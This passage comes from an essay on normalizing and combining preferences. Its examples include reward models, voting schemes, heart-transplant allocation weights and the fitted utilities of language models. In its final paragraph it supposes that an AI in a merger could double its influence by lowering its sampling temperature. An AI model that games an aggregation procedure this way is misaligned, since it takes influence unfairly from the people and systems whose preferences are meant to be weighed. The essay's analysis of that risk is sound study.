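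Rescaling would matter more in the trolley and chatbot data than in the kidney and food data. In the first two, people disagree about which features are good, so rescaling would shift influence from one side to another. In the kidney and food data, people differ mostly in the size of their weights. If everyone's weights were in exactly the same proportions, no rescaling could change how the combined objective ranks the options.

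Using the unit also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when people's answers are partly random, anyone can gain by answering as if their preferences were stronger, and that exaggerating further always helps. The incentive disappears if each person votes for one option on each question, because a vote doesn't record how strong a preference is. Voting this way also requires no common unit.

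The drawback is that the majority wins even when it cares little and the minority cares a great deal. This can lose almost all of the achievable total utility, though the loss was limited in the four datasets. Anyone who rejects the scale Wojtowicz and colleagues use to measure this loss could also reject the measurement.

One way to vote question by question is to draw a person at random for each question and follow their choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match or closely approach this procedure's average result, because the model's answers are also random. If the question were whether to bring about P or Q, a model that answered P 60 percent of the time would give A and B the same prospects as a 60–40 draw between them.

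Developers could also add a floor that keeps anyone from ending up worse off than they would with random answers. This needs no common unit, because it compares each person's result with that person's own baseline. On the chatbot data, some people fell below their baseline when the model maximized total utility, when it learned from pooled answers and when it followed random people. The floor protected them but lowered the average. Adding it has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their baseline.

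### Weights of length one

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) state their normalization openly in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a system that allocates donor hearts. The results covered six outcomes, including the years of life gained per donor, the survival rate on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. After about 40 questions per person, an algorithm estimated how much weight each person gave each outcome.

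The answers determine only the ratios between a person's weights. The study scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, then averages them. It does this for a practical reason, since part of the algorithm uses weights in this form, while another part needs weights that add up to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging requires some common normalization and that they could have averaged weights that add up to 1 instead.

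The two forms are equivalent for one person but not for a group. Suppose Ann cares only about life years and Bob cares equally about all six outcomes. If each person's weights add up to 1, Ann gives life years a weight of 1 and Bob gives them 1/6, so life years get 58 percent of the combined weight. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1 instead, each of Bob's weights is 0.41 and together they come to 2.45, while Ann's total is still 1. Life years get 41 percent of the combined weight in that case.

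Each form corresponds to a rule from the earlier sections. The study measures each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, so if every combination of outcomes were possible, a person's utility would run from 0 to the sum of her weights. Making the weights add up to 1 would then be range normalization. Scaling the weights to length one would be variance normalization if the six outcomes varied independently and by the same amount.

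The results also depend on how the study scales the outcomes. If the maximum distance on the list were longer, each mile would take up less of the scale, and a person's weight on distance would have to rise to represent the same preferences. Someone who cared about distance would then have less influence on everything else.

Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a policy to maximize the averaged utility and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95 percent of what was possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current US policy. It did better than the current policy on every outcome except distance (731 miles per donor against 610), which had an average weight of 4 percent, so it would beat the current policy under any normalization that left distance with a small weight.

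The choice of normalization matters more in comparing the new policy with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years. That rule achieved 92 percent. It gained slightly more life years per donor than the new policy (10.21 against 10.10) but gave transplants to fewer disadvantaged patients. Giving more influence to people like Ann would narrow the difference between the two and might reverse it.

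### Do language models have utilities of their own?

The systems described so far combine what people want, but AIs that merged would have to combine their own goals. It therefore matters whether researchers can measure those goals.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The functions fitted larger models better. They also gave exchange rates between outcomes within a single model. GPT-4o, for example, seemed to value lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in others.

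Comparing two models still requires a common unit. The study treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with its own average and spread, and researchers have to set the unit by convention, such as by giving the averages a variance of 1 over the outcomes tested. The unit then depends on which outcomes they included, as it did for A and B.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences researchers attribute to language models can also change with the format of the question. Much of GPT-4o's apparent preference for some lives over others disappeared when it could answer that the options were equal. Forcing a choice can make a slight lean look like a consistent preference.

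Using a model's random errors as the unit, as reward models do with people, would create another problem, because the randomness of a language model's answers depends on a setting called temperature. If a model answers a question with a single word, halving the temperature doubles the gap between outcomes that the Bradley–Terry formula infers, although the model still ranks them the same way. An AI whose weight in a merger depended on that gap could double its influence by changing the setting.
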